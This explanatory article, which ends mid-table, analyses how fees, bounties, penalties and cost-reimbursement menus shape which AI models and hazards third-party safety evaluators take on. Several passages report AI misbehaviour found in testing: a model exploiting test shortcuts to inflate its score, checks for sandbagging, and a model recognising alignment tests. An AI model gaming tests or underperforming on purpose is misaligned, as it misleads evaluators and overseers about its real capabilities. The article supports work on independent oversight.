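# Paying third-party AI safety evaluators: how fees affect which models, hazards and hard cases they take on

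## Who tests AI systems from outside, and how they are paid

In a third-party AI safety evaluation, someone independent of the company that built an AI system tests it or checks claims about its safety. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and for bad behaviour such as deception. They also look for weaknesses in safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitors that block misuse. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which studies how well models work autonomously; Apollo Research, which tests for deception; and SecureBio, which covers biological risks. Others are companies, individuals, or government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

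The field is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom put the number of organisations at a few dozen worldwide. With so few people, most of the tests one might want never happen, and someone has to choose which to run. Pay is one plausible influence on that choice. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that randomly varies AI safety evaluators' fees, so the direct evidence is mainly what evaluators and developers have published about their own arrangements. These documents are good evidence of which arrangements exist, but not of whether a different fee would have changed which tests were done.

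### From access to report

An engagement, meaning one agreed piece of evaluation work, starts with access to the model. Shallow access, which Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, lets the evaluator send the model inputs and read its outputs. Deeper access might include the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and weights, or a "helpful-only" version that the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

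SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 illustrates how outside testing works. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests, including one with 322 questions about practical virology. The model scored 52% on that test, higher than every human expert who had taken it. SecureBio also gave the model multi-step tasks using biology software, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio then published a report with the scores, the test conditions and the questions it could not settle.

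A test's design strongly affects its result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) emphasizes the harness (the prompts, tools and control software around the model) and the budget of computing and attempts. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

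Evaluators also have to check that a score is real, which takes effort that costs money and can change the result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and discounting those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

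People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, and verification as confirming that a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims against evidence and standards. An auditor might therefore ask how a company protects its model weights or decides on a release, which prompting the model would not reveal.

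A red-teamer has the narrower job of making the system fail or behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, calls this adversarial testing and describes testers who write jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) or wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation. For example, a capability evaluation measures a model's knowledge of virology, while a red-teamer tries to trick the public version into giving that knowledge to someone with bad intentions.

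A researcher at Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck instead distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Running a dangerous-capability test generates a fact, while judging whether the evidence in a company's risk report supports its conclusion is analysis. He doubts that the same organisations should do both, since the skills seem so different. This matters for pay because the costs differ too. A reviewer mostly needs documents and expert time, while a tester may also need a lot of computing and a specially prepared model.

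### Forms of payment

The table lists the main ways to pay for this work. The bounty and the grant-funded example are real, and the other examples are illustrations with invented figures.

| Form of pay | What determines the payment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing about the case: every audit earns the same, whatever its difficulty or result | A developer pays $100,000 per pre-release test, for a minor update and a flagship model alike |
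| Hourly or milestone pay | Time worked, or agreed pieces of work delivered | A biologist bills $200 an hour for questioning a model |
| Difficulty-weighted fee | A difficulty score given to the case | An easy model earns the evaluator $50,000 and a hard one $150,000 |
| Bounty | A qualifying failure that the tester finds | OpenAI offers $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Accuracy-linked pay | How well the findings hold up in a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the work | An evaluator earns a 10% bonus if a second team reproduces its results |
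| Miss penalty | A problem that the evaluator failed to find and that later comes to light | A client withholds a fifth of the fee for a year, and keeps it if such a problem appears |
| Grant-funded work | A donor's or public funder's decision, with no fee from the developer | METR tests models on donors' money |

The bounty in the table, described in Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), was for a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across many prompts. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial successes, and participants had to keep their findings confidential.

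In practice, payment arrangements are often mixed. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, and some decline it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It also belongs to a consortium that won a three-year European Commission contract, for which it will deliver ready-made and custom biological tests. This kind of contract suits payment by milestone.

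METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns away donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free model access, and NPR reported that METR has disclosed that this access and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. An evaluator funded by grants can therefore still depend on the companies it evaluates. Refusing fees has not prevented METR from working with major developers. METR's *Why donate?* lists a pilot risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part.

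OpenAI and SecureBio both have a rule that payment for an assessment never depends on the results. The rule is meant to stop developers from buying favourable verdicts. Read literally, it also excludes bounties, and probably penalties for missed problems and accuracy-linked pay, because these all depend on what the tester found or failed to find. OpenAI avoids the conflict by running its bounty separately from its third-party assessments. A difficulty-weighted fee complies with the rule as long as someone sets the difficulty score before the work begins.

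Under the developer-pays model, the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Outsider Oversight* that a consultant hired this way may be considered a "third party" but not "external" oversight, because the company pays. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and company payments. They warned that competition for contracts could lead evaluators to rubber-stamp their audits, but thought there was too little evidence on the alternatives to recommend one. An article in Tech Policy Press called philanthropic support unpredictable and proposed a fund that would pool money from many AI companies to pay for independent assessments.

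### What pay could change

An evaluator has to decide whether to accept an engagement, which hazards to test, and how much effort to spend on the hardest tests. A payment rule can change one of these decisions without changing the others. For example, if a developer offers triple the usual fee for an unusually difficult model, the evaluator may well accept. But the fee is the same whether its experts then spend 20 hours on the model or 200, so they have no financial reason to do more than the contract requires. Hourly pay covers the extra hours, but the experts may not spend them on the hardest tests. A bounty mainly affects which hazards testers choose, because they earn money only for finding failures on the sponsor's list.

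Factors other than money also affect these decisions. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators set priorities partly by how risky a system seems and what they would learn from the work, for instance by trying a new type of access. Many specialise, so a biosecurity group that leaves out hacking tests may lack the staff for them. SecureBio reserves the right to modify or decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate. Doing so would be selective engagement (accepting some models, hazards or tests and avoiding others), but a higher fee shouldn't remove the reason for it.

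### Hard cases

A hard case is an engagement or test that an evaluator has some reason to avoid, most obviously its cost. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. It asked outside assessors to review its method and results rather than repeat the experiment, on the grounds that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure.

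Other tests are likely to end without a clear answer. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform (known as sandbagging) when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but OpenAI reported that its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. It is hard to know how a model that recognises a test would behave outside one.

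Some cases put the evaluator at risk. Brundage and colleagues noted that assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access to future models, and so may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings. Researchers may also face legal risk if testing a platform's defences against abuse requires breaking its terms of use. An evaluator that clears a model shortly before a disaster will have to defend its assessment.

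Finally, a case can be hard because the evaluator can't get the right version of the model or can't use it for long enough. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

These difficulties overlap, since short access tends to produce unclear answers, but higher fees help with only some of them. A higher fee can cover computing and expert time, and it may compensate an evaluator for some risk to its reputation, but it can't supply model internals that the developer won't share or a method for detecting sandbagging that nobody has invented yet.

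### Missing tests and inconclusive ones

Counting the tests that nobody published is a poor way to measure what evaluators avoid, because developers also influence which tests are done and published. Developers invite the evaluators, decide what access to give and when, and often control publication. OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, which it presents as a check on confidentiality and accuracy. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers, as Brundage and colleagues observed. If a model's release documents contain no outside test for chemical weapons, for example, an evaluator may have refused to do one, but the developer may also never have asked, or may have offered too little access or time, or the evaluator may have done the work and been unable to publish it. Telling these explanations apart would take a record of offers and refusals,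 and the contracts are usually confidential.

An evaluator can also take on a hard case and report that it could not reach a conclusion, or publish its results with a warning about what they leave open. METR gave such a warning in its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, stating that the test setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had only limited access to information important for interpreting the results (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2026). An evaluator that reports this way is not avoiding hard cases, though readers may not get the firm verdict they wanted. SecureBio commits to stating in its public reports when its access was insufficient.

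For its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio measured how often the model refused hazardous biology requests, but with OpenAI's filters off it could not draw a clear conclusion about refusals in the released product. It also disclosed that it had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model. The report doesn't say why, but having one week of access would be enough to explain the omission, which is therefore at best weak evidence of avoidance. SecureBio was able to run the refusal test on a later model after a limited release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

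Evaluators who grade companies face a similar problem when information is missing. They can give their best guess, but Buck argued that a developer with something bad to hide then benefits from hiding it. If they instead mark the developer down for secrecy, they risk their own credibility. He recalled that AI Lab Watch, a site that rated AI companies, initially scored Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff took the ratings less seriously as a result.

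How evaluators are paid affects whether it is worth their while to report honestly that they could not reach a conclusion. An evaluator on a flat fee earns the same for an inconclusive result as for a confident one, while an evaluator paid by bounty earns nothing for it, however much work it did.

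## What flat and difficulty-weighted fees do to the choice of cases

An evaluator deciding whether to take a case weighs money and reputation together. Let *F* be the fee and *G* the reputational gain, for example from being the first outsider to test a new kind of model. Let *C* be the cost in staff time and computing, and *L* the expected reputational loss, which is the chance of an embarrassing mistake multiplied by the damage it would do. In the simplest model, the evaluator accepts the case when

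*F* + *G* > *C* + *L*

A contract has to leave the agent (whoever does the work) at least as well off as he would be elsewhere, as Holmström explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). Economists call this a participation condition. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) get a similar effect by giving the agent one action that costs nothing, so he can always opt out.

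For an evaluator, "elsewhere" usually means another evaluation. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so a team that takes a hard case often gives up an easier one, and *C* should include the income it would have earned from that easier case. For an evaluator funded by grants, *F* may be zero, and *G* must then include the value it places on the work itself.

Readers can use a model like this to work out which facts would matter, but not how many cases AI evaluators refuse because of pay. The dollar figures in this section are invented for illustration.

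### A flat fee

Suppose a client pays a flat fee of $300,000 per evaluation, and three cases would cost the evaluator $150,000, $280,000 and $450,000. The evaluator would make $150,000 on the first case and $20,000 on the second, but lose $150,000 on the third. Leaving reputation aside, it would turn down the third case and any other that costs more than $300,000.

Reputation can also change which cases an evaluator accepts. Suppose the $280,000 case carries a 5% chance of a mistake that would cost the evaluator $500,000 in future work. The expected loss of $25,000 is more than the profit, so the evaluator now refuses this case too. But it would accept the $450,000 case if the prestige or knowledge gained were worth more than $150,000 to it.

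A short-staffed evaluator may turn down hard cases even when they cost less than the cut-off. If it has time for only two cases and is offered two that would cost it $150,000 each and one that would cost $280,000, it earns the most by taking the two cheaper ones, even though the third would also have been profitable.

If the client raises the flat fee to $460,000, the evaluator accepts all three of the original cases, but the client pays $1.38 million for work that costs $880,000, and most of the excess goes to the easiest case.

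The evaluator could also avoid a loss by accepting the $450,000 case and doing only $280,000 worth of work on it, perhaps by running the standard question sets and cutting the days its experts would have spent probing the model by hand. Whether it can do this depends on the contract. If the client specifies each step and checks that it happened, the evaluator has to do the work or refuse the case, but if the contract only requires an assessment of biological risk, the evaluator has a lot of freedom to cut work. Health economists have studied the same two responses in hospitals that receive a fixed price per patient. They call avoiding the severely ill "dumping" and undertreating them "skimping".

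A superficial evaluation is probably worse for the public than a refusal. Whoever offered the case knows about a refusal and can look for another evaluator, but a superficial evaluation produces a report that may look much like a thorough one.

### Adding a difficulty score

Now suppose that the client pays $100,000 plus $100,000 for each point of difficulty. If the three cases are scored 1, 2 and 4, the fees are $200,000, $300,000 and $500,000, each above the cost of the case. The evaluator accepts all three for a total of $1 million, $380,000 less than the client would pay with a flat fee high enough to get the same result. The main attraction of a difficulty-weighted fee is that the client can pay more for hard cases without also overpaying for easy ones.

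But two cases with the same difficulty score can have very different costs. If two cases both score 3 and each earns $400,000, but one costs $300,000 and the other $500,000, the evaluator takes only the cheaper one. The evaluator no longer has a reason to avoid high scores as such, but among cases with the same score it still avoids those that are harder than the score suggests.

Under difficulty-weighted fees, an evaluator can still choose the less expensive cases within a score because it often knows things that the score leaves out. Whoever sets the score can count the hazards to test and check whether the model uses tools. The evaluator may also know that one developer answers technical questions within the hour while another takes a week, or that models from a certain family tend to recognise tests. How much selection remains depends on how widely costs vary among cases with the same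 score and how much of that variation the evaluator can foresee. If it can foresee none, it has no basis for choosing between those cases, though it may still test less thoroughly once it discovers that a case is expensive.

A finer scale would reduce the variation within each score. It would also require more judgement calls, and the people making them would need to know in detail what each kind of test costs.

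Selection can also distort the client's records. If evaluators complete only the cheaper cases that score 3, the records will show an average cost of about $300,000 for that score, and the client may conclude that a $400,000 fee is too generous. Cutting the fee to $350,000 would increase an evaluator's loss on a $500,000 case from $100,000 to $150,000. To avoid this mistake, the client would have to collect cost estimates for the cases that evaluators turned down.

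A score that tracks cost also fails to compensate evaluators for cases that are cheap to run but could damage their relations with developers. Checking whether a developer's published safety claim is false might cost only $150,000 and score 1, for a fee of $200,000. If the evaluator expects $80,000 of damage to those relations, more than its $50,000 margin, it refuses. The client could add points for reputational risk, but this risk is harder to estimate than computing costs, and a developer that pays its own evaluator is unlikely to agree to pay extra because it might retaliate.

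### Work that is hard to measure

So far the fee has depended only on the case. Clients can also pay for what the evaluator does within a case, such as the number of tests it completes, which creates a different problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides his attention among tasks when the principal (whoever hires him) can measure some of them better than others. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good writing and speaking.

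In their model the agent receives a fixed amount plus a rate of pay, α, for each unit of measured output. With only one task, the best rate (when a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal) is

α = 1 / (1 + *r*σ²*c*″)

Here *r* is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the measurement noise, and *c*″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort rises. The rate is always between 0 and 1, and it falls as measurement gets noisier, because the agent then bears more risk from things he can't control.

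A second task that nobody can measure changes the answer. The numerator of the formula for the measured task becomes

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much more costly unmeasured work becomes when the agent does more measured work, and *C*₂₂ is how much more costly it becomes when the agent does more unmeasured work. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive, and the principal should pay less for the measured task than it would if that were the agent's only job. The reduction grows with the value of the unmeasured work.

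In the extreme case, an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to the other. An agent will then do both only if he gains the same from the last hour spent on each. Since the unmeasured task earns him no extra pay, the measured task can't either. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, even if the agent doesn't mind risk and the measured part is valuable.

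Suppose an evaluator has 100 days of expert time for an AI evaluation and earns a $4,000 bonus for each standard test, which takes two days. Open-ended investigation earns no bonus, so each day spent on it means $2,000 in lost bonuses. Yet it may produce the most important findings, since nobody can write a standard test for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. A client that paid by the number of tests would also pay nothing for human review of whether a model's successes were real, so evaluators would do less of it. Brundage and colleagues worry about audits turning into a checkbox exercise and want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, but pay per test would encourage box-checking and discourage such adjustments.

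The unmeasured part may also be growing. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to the training of AI models. It argues that test coverage declines towards zero as models get more tools, because the number of ways to combine tools grows much faster than the number of tests people can build.

Holmström's lecture describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. A principal can pay for it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the rewards for competing work. In AI evaluation, the first might mean paying for accuracy as measured by back-checks, and the second means no longer paying per test.

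A client can vary the fee with the difficulty of the case and still fix it within each case. This reconciles the multitask result, which favours fixed pay, with the acceptance model, which shows how fixed pay leads to refusals. If the client agrees on $500,000 for a hard model before the work starts, the evaluator has a reason to accept, and earns nothing extra by running 50 quick tests instead of investigating the one odd result. But if the difficulty score depends on the number of tests, the evaluator again has a reason to run many quick ones.

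In arguing for fixed pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit and, within it, will divide their time as the principal prefers. That seems plausible for a nonprofit whose staff joined because they worry about AI, but less so for a company that competes on price, which may respond to a fixed fee by doing as little as possible of everything. The supporting evidence also comes from quite different work. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent representatives when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but firms that differ in how well they can measure sales probably differ in other ways too.

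They also conclude that principals should put easily measured tasks in one job and poorly measured tasks in another. A client could buy standard tests from one evaluator at a price per test, and pay another a fixed fee to investigate whatever looks suspicious. Neither would then have to choose between the two kinds of work. But the investigator would know the model somewhat less well without running the tests, and the developer would have to arrange access for two teams at short notice.

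A client could also try to make the unmeasured work measurable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people who check an AI system's output and earn a bonus for correcting it. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to catch, so rewarding careful checking gets more and more expensive. The paper proposes planting a small share of tasks on which the AI is expected to fail. In the paper's model, the checker's effort then depends on the share of planted tasks and the size of the bonus, and no longer on the AI's accuracy. For safety testing, a client might plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. But the flaw would have to resemble the unknown ones the client cares about, and building a convincing one could itself require a research project.

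### Who sets the difficulty score

The evaluator usually knows most about what a case will cost, but under difficulty-weighted fees it earns more when the case gets a high difficulty score. A developer that pays the fee prefers a low score. The administrator of a pooled fund has less at stake but also knows less, so it would probably have to rely on what the evaluator and the developer tell it.

Holmström's lecture includes a simple model of a measure that people can manipulate. Measured output is the sum of useful effort and manipulation, and the principal values only the useful effort. Raising the reward for measured output produces more of both, so the best reward is smaller than the full value of the useful work. His example is Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge,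 and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

Under difficulty scoring, an evaluator could raise its fee by making ordinary cases look hard. At $100,000 per point, an evaluator that spends $5,000 on a scoping report that exaggerates the difficulty, and so gets a case moved from 2 to 3, receives 20 times what it spent. The client could weaken this incentive by paying only $50,000 per point, but the case that costs $450,000 and scores 4 would then earn $300,000, and the evaluator would refuse it again. A rate high enough to attract evaluators to hard cases also makes exaggeration profitable, so the client needs another safeguard, such as having someone without a stake check a sample of the scores.

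Whole-number scores make the problem worse near the boundaries between scores, where a small change in judgement can change the fee by $100,000. Holmström describes salespeople who shift sales from one month to the next when a bonus depends on reaching a monthly target, and notes that paying them in proportion to sales removes the reason to do this. Similarly, if the fee rose smoothly with estimated cost, less money would depend on each disagreement about a score, although evaluators would still gain from a high estimate.

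The effect of a difficulty-weighted fee also depends on what counts as difficulty. METR, which commissions tasks for testing AI agents, asks for tasks that take a human professional at least six hours and prefers some to take more than 20, but says that tasks shouldn't be difficult for incidental reasons. The same distinction applies to evaluations. A case may be hard because the model can hide its abilities, or because the developer's software keeps crashing. Both raise the evaluator's costs, and an evaluator that isn't paid for the crashes may refuse the case. Paying for them doesn't in itself reward anyone for fixing the software, but if the developer pays the fee, a higher charge for poor access gives it a reason to improve access. If a pooled fund pays, other companies bear most of the cost, unless the fund charges the developer responsible.

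A client can avoid scoring difficulty by setting prices according to the depth of the work. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. The first corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two not yet feasible. They don't attach prices to the levels, but a client could, and the evaluator would have little room to exaggerate the difficulty because the client chooses the level. Evaluators would still favor easier cases within each level, since some companies are much harder to audit than others at the same depth.

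### Difficulty that emerges during the work

A client can set a case's difficulty score before the work begins, as a forecast, or afterwards, when it partly reflects the evaluator's own choices. If an evaluator spends $450,000 on a case, the case may have been hard, or the evaluator may have handled an ordinary one badly.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) shows that even the person working on a problem can struggle to tell whether the problem is hard or their approach is flawed. In the model, a solver can pay to come up with a new approach, which may be flawed. Work on a valid approach eventually produces a breakthrough, sooner if the problem is easy, while work on a flawed one never does. A long stretch without a breakthrough could therefore mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. The solver's best strategy is to alternate between trying new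 approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knew the difficulty from the start would never return to an abandoned approach.

A red-teamer who has failed for two weeks to break a model's safeguards is in a similar position. The safeguards may be strong, or the red-teamer may have tried the wrong attacks. One difference is that a well-supported finding that the safeguards held can still be useful.

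Wu then lets an investor pay the solver a share of the value of success. The solver tries fewer new approaches than would be best and stays too long with each one, because it bears the full cost of coming up with them but gets only part of the benefit. If the difficulty is known, the investor should offer a larger share for early success, because new approaches tried early remain useful later. Uncertainty about difficulty has the opposite effect, because both sides become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, and it may then take a larger share to keep the solver exploring. The best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. This applies most directly to bounties, but it also suggests that under fixed difficulty scores, an evaluator has the most reason to stop exploring when a case turns out to be harder than its score.

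Suppose a case has a difficulty score of 2 and pays $300,000 when the evaluator delivers a report. After spending $200,000, the evaluator discovers that a proper investigation would cost another $250,000, while a superficial report would cost $30,000. It would make $70,000 from the superficial report and lose $150,000 on the proper investigation. If the client agrees to raise the score to 4, the fee rises to $500,000 and the proper investigation makes $50,000. That is still less than the superficial report makes at the original score, so an evaluator that cares only about money would write the superficial report whether or not it asked for the higher score.

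If revisions are easy to get, evaluators will also report unexpected difficulty more often than it occurs. The client could ask a second evaluator to confirm each request, or pay by the hour for a short scoping study before fixing the main fee. The scoping should be done by someone who won't do the main job and so gains nothing from a high score. Both safeguards take time and scarce experts, and a short notice period may not leave enough time for a separate scoping study.

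### Alternatives to a difficulty score

The client could instead reimburse costs, let the evaluator choose from a menu of contracts, or assign cases without asking the evaluator. The table applies these rules to the three original cases, which cost $150,000, $280,000 and $450,000. It assumes that the evaluator has time for all of them, does each one properly and spends no more than necessary.

| Payment rule | Cases the evaluator does | Total paid |
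|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $300,000 | The two cheaper ones | $600,000 |
| Flat fee of $460,000 | All three | $1,380,000 |
| $100,000 plus $100,000 per difficulty point | All three | $1,000,000 |
| Costs plus $40,000 | All three | $1,000,000 |
| Menu: $300,000 flat, or costs plus $40,000 | All three | $1,110,000 |
| Flat fee of $300,000 with compulsory assignment | All three | $900,000 |

The assumption about costs makes cost reimbursement in particular look better than it is. An evaluator that gets all its costs back has no reason to refuse an expensive case, but it also has no reason to economise, and it may claim for more than the work required. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, found that high-cost firms in their model pad their costs more than low-cost firms do. They also found that the best payment scheme tolerates some padding, because this reduces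 the excess profits of low-cost firms. If evaluators behave similarly, padding would be worst in the hard cases, where a client knows least about what the work should cost. The client can check computing bills fairly easily, but it's hard for them to tell whether an expert needed 15 hours or 40 to understand a strange result.

Cost reimbursement does protect quality better than a fixed price. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey of Tirole's work on regulation, explains that a firm with a fixed price can raise its profit by lowering quality, whereas a firm that passes on its costs has less reason to. This matters most when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. That seems clearly true of AI evaluations, and buyers may not be able to judge their quality afterwards either. Reimbursement doesn't cover reputational loss, however, so an evaluator that fears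 angering a developer may refuse a case even when all its expenses are reimbursed.

A menu of contracts is meant to keep some of the incentive to economise. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) considered a regulator that can see what a firm finally spends but doesn't know how efficient the firm is or how hard it tries to save money. A single fixed price would have to be high enough for the least efficient firm to participate, which would give large profits to the efficient ones. In their solution, the firm announces its expected cost and receives a lump sum plus a share of any overrun, with both amounts depending on the announcement. The regulator sets the terms so that the firm earns most by announcing truthfully. The most efficient firm chooses a fixed price and keeps everything it saves, while less efficient firms accept a smaller lump sum in exchange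 for having the regulator cover part of any overrun.

The menu in the table is a crude version with two options. An evaluator does better with the flat fee if it expects to spend less than $260,000, and with reimbursement if it expects to spend more. It therefore takes the $150,000 case at the flat fee and the other two at cost plus $40,000. Nobody has to score the cases, because the evaluator's choice shows how hard it expects each one to be. In the table, the menu costs the client $110,000 more than reimbursing everything, but it gives the evaluator a reason to keep costs down on the easy case. Whether that is worth the extra money depends on how much the evaluator would otherwise waste.

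The theoretically best menu is complicated, and designing it requires knowing how costs are distributed across firms. Dütting and colleagues similarly criticize optimal contracts in general because they are often hard to interpret and small errors in the inputs can change them. Simple menus may be good enough. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by William Rogerson that, under certain assumptions, a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement always captures at least three quarters of the benefit of the best menu. Some US regulators have offered firms this kind of choice. But telephone regulators have years of accounts to work from, whereas AI evaluation contracts are mostly confidential. A client will overpay for easy cases if it sets the fixed price too high, and will end up reimbursing costs in nearly every case if it sets the price too low.

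Menus also work less well when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. If a firm lowers its costs by investing in cheaper methods, the regulator may be tempted to cut its payments, and a firm that expects this may not invest. Similarly, an evaluator that builds better automated tests could be offered a lower flat fee next time.

Competitive bidding can also set a price without a scorer, since evaluators would ask for more when they expect a case to be expensive. But the lowest bidder might be planning to do the least work, so the client would need to reward quality as well. *Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses auctions in which the winner also receives a payment based on the quality that the auctioneer observes afterwards. As the number of bidders grows, the best policy approaches giving the winner the full value of any improvement in quality.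 Evaluation doesn't fit these conditions well, because few organisations could bid on any one hazard and the client may never observe the quality of what it bought.

Compulsory assignment removes the evaluator's choice of cases. Holmström points out that firms rely on job assignments and rules much more than on performance pay, partly because performance is hard to measure within a firm. Government bodies can already tell their own staff what to test. For independent evaluators, an administrator could make accepting assigned cases a condition of membership in a programme, or assign cases at random, as researchers have tried with auditors in another field. In the table, compulsory assignment at the flat fee of $300,000 is the cheapest way to get all three cases done. The evaluator loses money on the $450,000 case but makes enough on the other two to end up $20,000 ahead.

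If the administrator assigns cases, the participation condition applies to the whole programme rather than to each case. An evaluator will join only if it expects the fees, on average, to cover its costs and make up for any harm to its reputation. A small organisation that does one evaluation a year can't count on losses averaging out. A single case that costs $450,000 would lose it $150,000 at a fee of $300,000, so it may stay out unless the administrator offers some insurance. The administrator also has to match cases to evaluators' expertise, and it can't ensure good work just by assigning a case. An evaluator that can't refuse a loss-making case has a stronger reason to avoid the loss by doing less work.

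## Paying for failures found versus penalising failures missed

A difficulty-weighted fee can persuade an evaluator to take a hard case, but it is the same whether the evaluator finds a dangerous flaw or overlooks it. To tie pay to the result, a client can offer a bounty for each failure found or take money back for each failure missed. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared the two in a mathematical model in *Both Eyes Open*, and concluded that bounties give private overseers of AI companies no lasting reason to do good work, whereas a payment that the government takes back after a miss can give them one. Their argument against bounties is strong where companies can see how thorough their overseer is. But overseers in the model cannot turn down a case, and a penalty for misses makes hard cases the least attractive.

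### A market for private regulators

The model is set in a regulatory market, an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) calls for governments to decide which outcomes they need and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. The regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence.

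In one example, a government wants to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It appoints a group of experts, who license a red-teaming company only if its work justifies high confidence that a model can't be misused in this way. The experts keep checking the company's performance and can suspend or revoke the licence.

Bova and his co-authors suspect that such regulators wouldn't invest in good methods, because good testing probably costs more than AI companies will pay for it. The government could add money, but in the model it can't tell good regulators from bad ones. A flat payment would raise every regulator's profit equally, so low quality would remain more profitable. The researchers consider two alternatives. Under "Bounty Incentives", the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under "Vigilant Incentives", it pays every regulator, but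 takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator let an unsafe company through.

### How the model works

Each regulator first chooses to be high-quality, which means paying for better tools and staff, or low-quality. The companies see this choice and then decide how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, taking precautions only if their regulator is high-quality.

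Companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. In the paper's main example, an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and has a 60% risk of disaster. The prize is worth 100 per unit of time, and a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the safe speed. Under the paper's formulas, these numbers mean that with a low-quality regulator, a company whose rival is unsafe earns 30 if it is also unsafe and loses 1 if it is safe. With a high-quality regulator that catches 60% of unsafe companies, being unsafe earns about 25 and being safe earns 39.

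This problem arises in a range of risks called the dilemma zone, where companies would do better if they were all safe, but competition pushes them all to be unsafe. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks between about 33% and 78%.

For the regulators, let *r*ₕ and *r*ₗ be the profits from high and low quality before any government payment, *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ the corresponding chances of exposing an unsafe company, and *g* the government's payment per company. The table gives each regulator's payoff and its value under the authors' numbers, which are *r*ₕ = −1, *r*ₗ = 0, *p*ₕ = 0.6, *p*ₗ = 0 and *g* = 1.2.

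| Companies' conduct | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
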